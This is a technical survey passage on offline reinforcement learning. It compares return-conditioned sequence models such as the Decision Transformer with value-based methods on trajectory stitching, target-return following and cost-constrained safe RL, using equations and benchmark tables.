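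$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\text{clone}}[f(s,g)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\text{logs}}[f(s,g)],$$

the difference between its success on pairs that a clone of the data would connect and its success on pairs that occur together in the logs. A policy that stitches well has a difference close to zero.

Using this definition, they found that most of the test pairs in D4RL's mazes, the standard benchmark, already occur together in the training data. A good score there, such as the goal-conditioned network's in *RvS*, is therefore weak evidence of stitching. They collected new data in the same mazes, confining each behaviour policy to its own region, and tested routes from one region to another. Both the Decision Transformer and the *RvS* network did poorly. Ten times as much data helped the Decision Transformer only slightly, and extra layers had no effect.

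Their remedy changes the training labels. For an action recorded in state $s$ on the way to goal $g$, the method finds a state $w$ similar to $g$ in another trajectory and replaces $g$ with a state that came after $w$. For the arm, lifting the cup at A leads to M, and another log goes from M to the shelf, so the lift becomes an example of how to get the cup onto the shelf. This improved the *RvS* network on five of six tasks with state inputs and on all four tasks with image inputs, by a factor of 2.5 in the best case.

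The method needs a measure of which states are similar, but not a value function. Ghugare and colleagues grouped states by ordinary distance, which worked surprisingly well even on images. Grouping this way could be dangerous for a robot arm, since a firm grip and one that is about to slip may look almost identical. The new label would then be an outcome that the arm can't reach.

Value-based methods also depend on similarity between states. In a realistic task, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so a Bellman update can carry value from one to the other only if the network gives similar states similar values. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from bootstrapping. They had agents move boxes around a small grid, and compared those that learned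 values by bootstrapping with those that learned them directly from recorded outcomes.

In one setting, the agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. With one box, the bootstrapping agent was almost perfect, and the others did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the bootstrapping agent never succeeded. It would carry one box ahead of the rest and so reach an arrangement it had never seen in training. In another setting, only the combination of start and goal was new, and the agents had seen every arrangement in training. Most of the agents without bootstrapping also generalised well in this setting, and a larger value network narrowed the gap between training and test performance for agents with and without bootstrapping.

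Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that scale matters more for stitching than whether an agent learns by bootstrapping. This seems to contradict the finding that extra layers don't help a Decision Transformer, but the grid agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience and all learned to score actions, whereas a Decision Transformer learns to imitate the actions in a fixed set of logs. The results show that stitching sometimes doesn't require bootstrapping, but not that a larger return-conditioned policy would stitch from fixed logs.

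### Forgetting an unhelpful past

At M, a Decision Transformer's context includes A, and all the relevant logs from A ended badly. Without that history, M would look like the start of a successful placement. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) therefore varies the context length. At each step, the model estimates the highest return that has followed the last $w$ steps, for several values of $w$, and chooses its action using the history with the highest estimate. At M, the estimate is 0 with the full history and nearly 1 with the current state alone, so the model drops the history and places the cup.

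On six D4RL running datasets, the variable-context model averaged 63.4, up from 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and close to IQL's 66.7. Nearly all of the improvement came from the medium-replay data, which mix many policies. Across eight datasets, including two for a four-legged robot, the model averaged 71.3, compared with 63.5 when its context was fixed at 20 steps and 60.5 at five steps.

However, the method helps with stitching only after the arm has reached M. The highest recorded return from A is 0.5 for any context length, so an arm at A still slides the cup onto the tray instead of going to M.

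The estimates of the highest return don't use bootstrapping, so they can't diverge in the way that Q-values can. They come from the same asymmetric squared error as in IQL, with $\kappa = 0.99$, but applied directly to recorded returns, so an estimate can be high because of luck rather than skill. If a grip succeeds 10% of the time purely by chance, its estimated return is about 0.92. IQL avoids much of this error by averaging over next states.

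### Generating the missing trajectories

A clone of the arm's logs would lift the cup and then place it in a third of its attempts from A. The data lack such a trajectory, but a simulator could supply one. Zhou and colleagues' method, MBRCSL, learns both parts of that simulation by supervised learning: a model of how the environment responds and a clone of the behaviour policy. It runs the clone inside the model, keeps the trajectories whose predicted return is higher than any in the dataset, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. (In the arm example, the threshold would have to be set separately for each starting state, because the logs that start with the cup in the gripper already earn 1.)

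MBRCSL was tested in a maze where half of the trajectories took a long detour to the goal and the other half followed the start of the short route and then stopped. The best return in the data was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, the Decision Transformer 57.2 and CQL 34.8. MOPO, which trains a value-based policy inside a learned model, averaged 77.9, but its results varied greatly between runs. Making the networks larger didn't improve the value-based methods.

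The simulated robot tasks resemble the arm example more closely. Some logs showed only the first half of a task, such as opening a drawer, and others showed only the second half, such as taking an object out of it. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| Task | MBRCSL | Clone of the data | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it in a tray | 48 | 7 | 22 | 0 |
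| Open a drawer and take out an object | 51 | 38 | 11 | 0 |
| Close one drawer, open another and take out an object | 68 | 61 | 34 | 0 |

The clone column shows how much of the stitching comes from imitation alone. In the last task, the clone succeeded 61% of the time, and the rest of the method added only seven percentage points.

MBRCSL avoids bootstrapping. Like the trajectory planners, though, it favours model errors and lucky outcomes, because it keeps only trajectories with high predicted returns. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem. In the exponential example, the clone chooses the good action as rarely as the behaviour policy did, so the method would still need about $10^{H/2}$ simulated trajectories to produce one that earns more than $H/2$.

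### Relabelling returns with learned values

The remaining remedies bring back a learned value function. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, use one to correct the labels. They first train CQL on the logs, then work backwards through each trajectory and compute

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is CQL's estimate of a state's value. In the log where the arm drops the cup, the return after M is 0, but $\hat V(M)$ is about 1 because other logs succeeded from there. The label for lifting the cup at A therefore rises from 0 to 1, while the label for dropping it stays at 0. An ordinary Decision Transformer trained on these labels can then follow a target of 1 from A all the way to the shelf.

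Taking the larger of CQL's value estimate and the trajectory's return is safe as long as CQL underestimates values, as it is designed to do. But the method never lowers a label, so although it helps with stitching, it doesn't correct returns that were high because of luck rather than skill.

The method clearly improved the Decision Transformer in three mazes with a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled with discounting | CQL |
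|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

The basic version did worse than CQL partly because it compared CQL's discounted values with undiscounted returns-to-go. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away has a value of only 0.37, so the value rarely exceeds the recorded return and most labels stay the same. Discounting both quantities fixed this, but the large maze needed a different $\gamma$ from the other two, and Yamagata and colleagues tuned their settings with access to the simulator.

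Relabelling didn't help on the ordinary running tasks, where the relabelled version averages 53.6 over six datasets and the Decision Transformer averages 55.6. When all the reward came at the end of the trajectory, relabelling could lower the score substantially. On Walker2d medium-replay, CQL overestimated the value of most states, these wrong values were used as labels, and the score fell from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL 20 times as conservative raised it to only 46.9. Supervised learning on the labels is stable, but it can't correct labels that an unstable method produced.

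### Adding a value function to the policy's loss

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the labels alone and change the training objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DT}}(\theta) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\,\pi_\theta(\tau))\big].$$

$L_{\text{DT}}$ is the Decision Transformer's usual squared error, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the action it predicts from the recent history and returns. The second term pushes this action towards higher values. The result is essentially TD3+BC with a Decision Transformer as the policy. To act, the policy predicts one action for each of several target returns and carries out the one with the highest $Q$, so the user doesn't have to find the right target.

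The hybrid averaged 89.8 on the nine running datasets, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer and 80.6 for CQL. An and Zhou reported a similar score of 88.8 on running tasks for a value-based method with a diffusion policy and no target return, so the value function may account for most of the hybrid's gain.

This design brings back more of the risks of value learning than relabelling does. Its values come from bootstrapping, so they can diverge or be too high. The policy exploits them twice, by following the gradient of $Q$ during training and by choosing the action with the highest $Q$ when it acts. Hu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution never takes an action absent from the data, but a network trained with squared error can still output the average of two recorded actions, which may not be in the data.

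The value targets also sum several recorded rewards before adding an estimate, and the drawback of these longer targets also affects stitching. A target that stops at M gives the lift a value of about 1, while one that continues to the drop gives it 0. Training uses targets of different lengths, so the estimate for the lift falls between these values.

### Robot policies conditioned on advantage

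In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence returned to Kumar and colleagues' idea of conditioning a policy on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's usual value. The paper describes a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, fits a value function to the collected trajectories, estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and reduces it to a yes-or-no label $I$ that shows whether the advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The policy learns to predict actions both with and without the label. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on exploration in the fine-tuning of such models, describes the objective as a mixture of the two, which amounts to maximising

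$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid o,\ell) + \alpha\,\log \pi(a \mid I, o,\ell)\big],$$

where $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $\alpha$ the weight on the labelled version. In use, the robot asks for actions with a positive label. It no longer needs a target return, and training can draw on poor attempts as well as good ones.

Whether this can stitch depends on how the advantage is calculated. If it is the recorded return minus the state's value, the lift at A gets a negative label, because every recorded lift ended in a drop. If it is the next state's value minus the current state's, the lift can get a positive label, because M has an average value of 2/3.

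The labels also depend on how the values are estimated. Averaging recorded returns gives A a value of 0.25, so lifting has an advantage of 0.42 and sliding has one of 0.25. With a threshold of 0, both count as good. The policy then chooses each half the time and averages 0.75, since it now always places the cup once it reaches M. A threshold of 0.3 would rule out sliding and give a perfect policy, but 0.35 would also rule out placing the cup at M, where the advantage is only 0.33. A bootstrapped value function gives A a value of 0.58, because it reflects what usually happens from M. Sliding then has a negative advantage, so a threshold of 0 rules it out. Bootstrapping makes the labels more useful for stitching, but it brings its usual instability.

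Errors in the value estimates do less direct harm here than in Hu and colleagues' method, because the policy only imitates recorded actions. An overestimate can mislabel a recorded action, but it can't by itself push the policy towards an action that isn't in the data. The yes-or-no label also limits the effect of a single extreme estimate, although it treats small and large improvements alike.

The danger grows if the user exaggerates the label's effect, as Decision Diffuser does with its return label. Suppose the policy makes a fast movement with probability 0.2 without the label and 0.4 with it, and otherwise moves slowly. Raising the ratio of the labelled to the unlabelled probabilities to the fourth power increases the probability of the fast movement to 0.93. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* warns that strong guidance of this kind can push actions to the extremes of what the model has learned and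 make the robot behave aggressively. Earlier work fixed the threshold at 0 and adjusted the strength of guidance during use, whereas RECAP adjusts the threshold.

RECAP can also repeat the process with newly collected experience, which would let the robot's own failures correct an overly optimistic value function. But to collect that experience, the robot must run a policy trained on the current labels, including any that are wrong.

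## Setting the target return and cost limits

A user can change the target return after training, so one return-conditioned policy can in principle stand in for a whole family of policies. A high target should make HalfCheetah sprint, and half as much should make it jog. A value-based policy normally offers only its best attempt. The extra control is worth having only if the policy obeys it. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) measures obedience by the expected gap between the return requested and the return earned:

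$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big|R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big|\Big].$$

### Do policies obey the target?

In 2021, Chen and colleagues varied the Decision Transformer's target return on Atari games and on D4RL tasks with medium-replay data. On every task, the return it achieved rose with the target. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Seaquest, a high enough target produced a return above the best in the data.

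In later tests, Decision Transformers followed the target return much less closely. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, found that on Hopper medium-replay a Decision Transformer followed only targets that were common in the data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, raised the target in steps of 100 across the range of D4RL returns on nine running datasets, with 30 runs per target. The Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error was 21.4 points of normalised score. On HalfCheetah, it hardly responded to the target.

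This error combines a failure to follow the target with an inability to reach it, because a policy that can't score above 43 will miss a target of 90 even if it follows targets as closely as it can. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scores 43 has an error of 29.7, and one that matches the target up to 43 and then levels off has an error of 24.8. On HalfCheetah medium, where the Decision Transformer's best score is about 43, its error was 29.2, almost the same as if it had ignored the target. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the same calculation gives 31.8 for ignoring the target and 29.1 for following it as far as possible, and the measured error was 30.9. An error of 30.9 isn't enough to tell whether the 2021 result on the same kind of data was wrong.

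A likely reason the achieved return doesn't match the target is that the target often adds little information to the state and history. For example, a fast-moving HalfCheetah is probably in the middle of a high-return run, and its speed is part of the state. If the state and history already predict the recorded action well, using the return as well does little to reduce the training loss.

Adding a value function to the loss can make a transformer follow the target return less closely. Hu and colleagues' transformer, which pushes every action towards higher values, had an average error of 34.2 in Yang and Zhang's tests. On Walker2d medium-expert its error was 63.7, close to the 69 of a policy that always aims for the highest return it can get. This is harmless if the user wants the highest return, but a user who wants a lower return can't get it by lowering the target.

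### Targets beyond the data

A user who wants the highest return still has to choose a target. If no recorded trajectory achieved that target from the current state, the input is out of distribution and the network has to extrapolate. It may reproduce the best behaviour in its training data or act erratically, and the training loss doesn't favour either.

The problem also grows during an episode. Suppose the best recorded run earned 3,000 over 1,000 steps, or 3 per step, and the user asks for 6,000. If the policy matches the best run, its remaining target after 900 steps is 3,300, which would require 33 per step over the last 100 steps. With an initial target of 3,000, the remaining target would be 300, a value that appears in the training data at that step.

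Pei and colleagues tested target returns above the best in the training data by removing the best trajectories from the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay datasets. The Decision Transformer did not reliably exceed the best remaining return, even though the simulated robots could clearly achieve higher returns.

Researchers often try several targets in the simulator and report the best result, as Paster and colleagues did, but a strictly offline setting does not allow this. A common fallback is to request the highest return in the dataset, but that return may be an outlier or the result of luck.

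### Letting the model propose a target

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion recorded steps from players at every stage of learning. A good return in one game may be impossible in another, so they needed a rule for setting each game's target return automatically.

Their solution was to put the observation before the return in the token sequence, so that the model learns to predict the return from the situation. At each step, it samples a target from its own prediction, tilted towards high values:

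$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, \dots) \;\propto\; P_\theta(R \mid \dots)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

With $\kappa = 10$ and returns from −20 to 100, each additional 12 points multiplies a return's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. Kumar and colleagues' 2019 derivation uses the same kind of exponential tilt.

Suppose the model predicts returns of 10, 40 and 70 with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. The tilt changes these probabilities to 12%, 62% and 26%, so the policy's target is usually 40 and sometimes 70. The tilt would raise a one-in-a-million chance of a return of 100 to only about one in 3,000. The target is therefore high but plausible if the predictions are accurate. In a random environment, the tilt also favours returns that depend on luck.

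Sampling a new target at every step also helps after a failure. Once the cup has rolled off the table, a model that predicts returns can lower its target, whereas subtracting the rewards received so far would leave the target at 1.

The model reached 126% of human performance on a typical game, compared with 101% for the players in the data. It beat a behaviour-cloning transformer of the same size in 31 of the 41 games. These results come from a single training run, so some of the differences in individual games may be noise.

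Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, argue that one exponential curve can't suit every game. In Time Pilot, even the best recorded returns are far below 100. In Amidar, the returns most typical of expert play are in the middle of the range. Tatematsu and Wachi replace the exponential with the share of logged episodes at each return that came from an expert. If 30 of the 40 episodes with a return of 50 came from an expert, the weight is 0.75.

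The method also corrects the model's predicted returns, which can differ greatly from those in the data. It compares the predicted and recorded return distributions over the first few frames and sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus their divergence. The prediction then gets a weight of $1/\alpha$, and the recorded frequencies get the rest. Neither change needs more training or trial runs, and together they improved play across many games. However, the expert episodes must be labeled in the logs, and the owner of the robot arm may not have those labels.

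### Training the policy to respond

Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, tries to make the policy respond to whatever target it receives. It adds four steps to training:

1. Predict the actions from the recorded returns, as usual.
2. Draw a random number $\delta$, add it to every return in the context window, and predict the actions again.
3. Estimate the value of both predictions with a critic, which is a learned value function $Q$.
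4. If the return went up but the action's value went down, or the reverse, add the difference in value to the loss.

Writing $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_i^{\delta}$ for the two predictions, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s_i,\hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\big) < 0\big]\;\big|Q(s_i,\hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\big|.$$

If raising the target from 50 to 60 lowers the action's value from 4.0 to 3.4, the penalty is 0.6. If the value rises to 4.1 instead, there is no penalty. Since only the order matters, a critic that overrates all actions equally does no harm.

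The penalty does not stop a policy from ignoring the target. Such a policy predicts the same action whatever the target, so it never violates the order and is never penalized. The model still has to learn what each target means from the ordinary supervised loss. Yang and Zhang help with this by adding a small convolution before the attention layers. Removing it raised the average error on the medium datasets from 9.2 to 14.2, although the best scores hardly changed.

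The critic learns by bootstrapping, with training targets that use the next action the policy would take if the returns in its input were raised by a fixed amount. With no increase, the critic learns the value of the recorded behaviour, while a very large increase brings it close to Q-learning restricted to recorded actions. On HalfCheetah medium, larger increases generally improved the score but made the policy's achieved returns match the requested returns slightly less closely.

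The table shows the errors in following the target:

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Hu and colleagues | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 30.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 29.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 19.8 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Average of nine running datasets | 21.4 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

Part of the improvement comes from Q-ALIGN DT's higher maximum score, which is 65 on HalfCheetah medium. A policy with that maximum would have an error of about 11.8 if it matched every target up to 65, so the measured 12.4 is close to the best possible. Matching targets more closely did not reduce performance. With a high target, Q-ALIGN DT averaged 95.2 on the nine datasets, compared with 89.8 for Hu and colleagues' method.

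A transfer test gives better evidence that the target return controls behaviour. Yang and Zhang tested whether HalfCheetah policies could run at a requested speed when controlled only by converting that speed into a target return. Q-ALIGN DT averaged a return of −142 and the Decision Transformer −765, where 0 would be perfect. A method trained on the speed task itself, with short expert demonstrations as prompts, reached −39.

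The theory explains only part of this improvement. Yang and Zhang show that requiring the right order shrinks the set of possible policies, which tightens a bound on the error. But the bound grows with only the fourth root of the logarithm of the set's size. With 100 target levels and 1,000 actions, the bound falls by about 16%, while the measured error fell by more than half.

As the target grows without limit, the ideal policy provably takes the action with the highest value if the data cover every action. Without that coverage, a very high target could lead the policy to choose an action that the critic overrates.

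### Checking the action before taking it

Doctor, a method from Pei and colleagues, makes the correction while the policy runs. It trains a transformer to fill in randomly hidden parts of recorded trajectories and to estimate action values with an asymmetric loss like IQL's. At each step of a run, it samples many returns close to the target, predicts an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target. If the target is 50 and three candidate actions have estimated values of 38, 47 and 61, it takes the one valued at 47.

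This check reduced the average error from 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker2d medium and from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah medium. On Hopper medium, the error fell only slightly, from 12.9 to 10.4, with only three training runs. Doctor could also follow targets somewhat above the best return in the data. It takes 0.013 seconds per action, compared with 0.010 for a Decision Transformer.

Low targets were harder to match. In a small maze, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. One likely reason is that the method aims to estimate the return from taking an action and then acting optimally. A single bad step barely lowers that return when 299 steps remain, so few actions have an estimated value near 10.

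The most practical test used EpiCare, a simulator of patients with eight artificial diseases, in which stronger treatment brings more benefit but also more adverse events. The data came from a policy that imitated cautious clinicians. With a target of 40% of the best recorded return, Doctor achieved a 22% higher return than behaviour cloning, with 52% fewer adverse events. With a target of 80%, its return was 65% higher, with 40% fewer adverse events. The Decision Transformer behaved almost the same at both targets.

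Lowering the target made treatment safer here because benefit and harm happened to rise together. In other tasks, a low return may only mean that the task was done badly. If the arm dropped cups in most of its low-return logs, a policy given a low target will tend to drop them too.

### A second budget for cost

A more direct way to ask for caution is to record harm separately. In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost $c_t \ge 0$ as well as a reward. The arm might incur a cost of 1 whenever it knocks something over. The aim is to earn as much as possible while keeping the average total cost within a limit $\kappa$:

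$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

Value-based methods usually learn a second value function for cost and subtract $\lambda$ times its estimate from the reward value. The weight $\lambda$ rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is fragile offline because cost estimates have to be compared with a fixed limit. Adding 3 to every reward estimate leaves the best action unchanged, but if the true cost is 22, the limit is 20 and the estimate is 19, an unsafe policy is classified as safe. Changing the limit also requires retraining.

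Their Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats the limit as another input. Each step has a cost-to-go token beside its return-to-go, and the user supplies a starting value for both. *CORMA* (2026), a recent design for several limits at once, describes how CDT subtracts each cost from the budget, just as it subtracts each reward from the target return:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

An arm with a cost budget of 5 that knocks over two cups has 3 left. If it knocks over six cups instead, the budget falls to −1, which never appears in the logs because costs are never negative. Unless the software stops the budget at zero, the policy has to extrapolate once it has exceeded the limit.

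Liu and colleagues found that adding the cost token alone could hardly ensure safety. One difficulty is that the target return and the cost limit may conflict. The researchers therefore relabel some safe trajectories with higher target returns than the trajectories earned, which teaches the policy to put the cost limit first when it can't satisfy both.

They also propose measuring how tempting a dataset is by taking the best return among trajectories below the cost limit and subtracting the best return among those at or above it. If the best safe run earned 80 and the best unsafe run earned 100, the measure is −20. Ordinary offline methods were often safe when the measure was large and positive, since the highest-return trajectory was then safe, but they did worse as it fell.

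*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised training teaches the model to match both the target return and the cost limit, although the cost limit is a maximum. With a limit of 20, a policy whose cost averages 20 will exceed the limit in many episodes, and the training doesn't favor a cost of 10 over 20 even when both would earn the same return.

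They extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound to two targets. The coverage $\alpha$ becomes the probability that a recorded trajectory has both the requested return and the requested cost. Suppose that one trajectory in ten earned the requested return, but only one in ten of those also had the requested cost. The bound in the earlier ten-step example would then rise from 1.2 to 10.2 (up to a constant), which exceeds the maximum return. The printed inequality for cost bounds how far the actual cost can fall below the request. A safety guarantee requires a bound on how far the cost can rise above the request, which can probably be proved by the same argument.

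Their own method, RCDT, keeps the two tokens and changes the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, R_t, C_t, \dots) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(s,a)].$$

The weight $W_\tau$ is higher for trajectories with high returns and low costs. $Q$ and $C$ are bootstrapped estimates of future reward and cost, and $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost is above a reference level. RCDT is therefore a hybrid that uses the kind of cost estimates Liu and colleagues distrusted, although the user can still change the cost limit without retraining.

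### How often policies exceed their limits

Bai and colleagues compared these methods on 34 simulated tasks, which included avoiding hazards, running under a speed limit and driving in traffic. Each task had three cost limits. The table counts the tasks on which a method's cost, as a multiple of the limit, averaged more than 1. Reward runs from 0 for the worst recorded trajectory to 1 for the best:

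| Method | Type | Tasks over the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Value-based | 26 of 34 | 0.61 |
| BEAR-Lag | Value-based | 20 of 34 | 0.33 |
| CPQ | Value-based | 14 of 34 | 0.17 |
| CDT | Return and cost targets | 11 of 34 | 0.53 |
| RCDT | Targets with value functions | 5 of 34 | 0.63 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | Imitation | 6 of 34 | 0.37 |
| TraC | Imitation of good trajectories, avoidance of bad ones | 4 of 34 | 0.51 |

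BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost penalty to methods that stay close to the recorded actions, and CPQ makes its value estimates conservative. All three exceeded the cost limit on more tasks than CDT did, even though they trained a separate policy for each limit. But CDT exceeded the limit on almost a third of the tasks, and in one driving task its cost was 2.5 times the limit. TraC exceeded the limit on the fewest tasks without using cost targets, so conditioning on a cost target isn't the only way to do better than these value-based methods.

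The counts probably understate the violations. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy that always incurs a cost of 15 exceeds the strictest limit by 50%, but it counts as safe because its ratio of cost to limit averages 0.875. The averages also don't show single episodes with very high costs.

### Constraints on diffusion plans

A planner can apply a constraint to the whole plan before the robot moves. The Decision Diffuser, for example, can take a constraint as its label instead of a return. Ajay and colleagues trained it on examples that each satisfied one constraint, such as one block standing higher than another. They then added up the adjustments for several labels to get plans that satisfied all the constraints. This method pushes the plan towards the constraints but doesn't check that the plan meets them.

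Overwriting entries in the plan, as Diffuser does with the start and the goal, sets those entries exactly but doesn't constrain the states in between. This is how some of Diffuser's plans could go through walls.

Another option is to generate many plans, discard those that a learned filter rejects, and pick the most promising of the rest. That last step can exploit the filter's mistakes, just as it exploits a model's. If 20 of 100 plans are unsafe and the filter misses 1% of unsafe plans, at least one unsafe plan gets through 18% of the time, and it may have the highest predicted return because it takes a short cut.

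FISOR, another method in Bai and colleagues' comparison, uses a diffusion model as its policy. It uses the data to estimate the largest region of states in which the agent can stay safe. The training objective treats safety as a strict requirement, but its success still depends on whether that estimate is right. FISOR's average cost was close to zero in the driving tasks, but on four tasks that involved moving in a circle, its cost was between 10 and 18 times the limit, worse than plain cloning of all the data.

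### Requested and guaranteed limits

None of the limits described so far is guaranteed to hold. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted CDT's actual cost against the requested cost. Some policies exceeded the requested cost, some stayed needlessly far below it, and some did both at different settings. To address this, they propose Provably Lifetime Safe RL, which keeps the trained policy fixed and learns how its target return and target cost relate to the return and cost it actually produces.

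Their theorem describes this relation. If $z$ is the pair of targets, $J(z)$ the average return and cost that result, $H$ the number of steps and $n$ the number of recorded trajectories, then

$$J(z) \approx z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z),$$

apart from a small bias. $\mathcal{F}$ is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard model for unknown smooth curves. Because the curve is smooth, a few measurements say something about nearby targets, with a margin of error.

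The method uses these margins to choose its live trials. Suppose the limit is 20. After some runs, the model predicts that a cost target of 15 leads to an actual cost of 17, give or take 1, and that a target of 18 leads to 20, give or take 2. The first target is safe to try, but the second could lead to a cost of 22, so the method doesn't try it until further runs narrow the margin. Because only two numbers need tuning, the search takes far fewer trials than training a policy online, but it needs at least one safe target to start from.

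Wachi and colleagues prove that the search finds nearly the best targets while staying within the cost limit with high probability. The proof assumes a nearly deterministic environment, data that cover the requested combination of return and cost, and a network that can represent the right policy. The guarantee also depends on live trials, so it isn't available in a strictly offline setting. It limits only the *average* cost, so a policy that costs 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 150 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 20, because its average is 15.

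## Measured performance and robustness

In theory, value-based methods should do better when outcomes are random or the best plan combines parts of several trajectories, and return-conditioned policies should do better when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Testing these predictions requires running both kinds of method on the same data. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava et al., 2023) compares the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on D4RL and Robomimic tasks, with five training runs for each result.

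### Frequent and delayed rewards

On the D4RL running tasks, they tested the usual rewards at every step and a version with the whole return moved to the last step. Cloning ignores rewards, so it has one score for both:

| Data | Decision Transformer, usual rewards | Decision Transformer, reward at the end | CQL, usual rewards | CQL, reward at the end | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.7 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
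| Medium-replay | 65.2 | 64.1 | 78.4 | 49.0 | 14.6 |
| Medium-expert | 103.6 | 103.2 | 105.4 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 77.5 | 76.6 | 83.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |

When rewards are given at each step, CQL scores six points higher than the Decision Transformer, and nearly three-quarters of that lead comes from the medium-replay data. In the 2021 results, the Decision Transformer was ahead of CQL, and most of its lead came from the same kind of data. When the reward is moved to the end of the episode, CQL's score falls by half and the Decision Transformer's hardly changes.

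Sparse rewards don't always favour the Decision Transformer over CQL. Delaying the reward also hides part of the state, which puts CQL at an extra disadvantage, so Bhargava and colleagues added Maze2D, which has a sparse-reward version without this side effect. CQL scored 19.9 on that version and the Decision Transformer scored 6.7. With dense rewards they scored 49.6 and 27.9, so the Decision Transformer lost a larger share of its score than CQL did when rewards were sparse. Maze tasks favour methods that can stitch together parts of different trajectories, and that seems to have mattered more than the delay.

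Delayed rewards alone don't explain CQL's poor results on Robomimic either. On data from partly trained agents, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts with sparse rewards and CQL in 30%. Frequent rewards raised CQL's success rate only to 35%, and it almost never managed to move a can with either kind of reward.

### What filtered cloning explains

Plain behavior cloning is a weak baseline on mixed data, so Omori and colleagues also tested cloning on filtered data. On the running tasks with delayed rewards, they kept the best 10% of trajectories. On Robomimic, they kept only the successful ones, which were 244 of 1,500 for lifting a cube and 716 of 3,900 for moving a can.

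Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on the running tasks, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. On Robomimic, filtered cloning had a success rate of 89% and the Decision Transformer 86%. The filtered cloning network had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine running datasets, but its average lead of 2.8 points would shrink to 0.4 without Hopper medium-replay. Judging by the spread between training runs, the full lead is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. A tie would still be enough for Omori and colleagues' argument, because filtered cloning is simpler and takes less compute.

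When the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go stays the same throughout the episode. One proposed explanation for why the Decision Transformer beat CQL and plain cloning in this setting is that the return-to-go labels each whole trajectory as good or bad, so conditioning on a high return amounts to imitating the good ones. On this account, the transformer itself contributed little to the result.

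One result complicates this. A Decision Transformer trained only on the filtered data averaged 72.9 on the running tasks, slightly worse than with all the data. It may learn something useful from poor trajectories, or a transformer may simply need more data than the filter leaves. (On Robomimic, filtering raised its success rate to 91%.)

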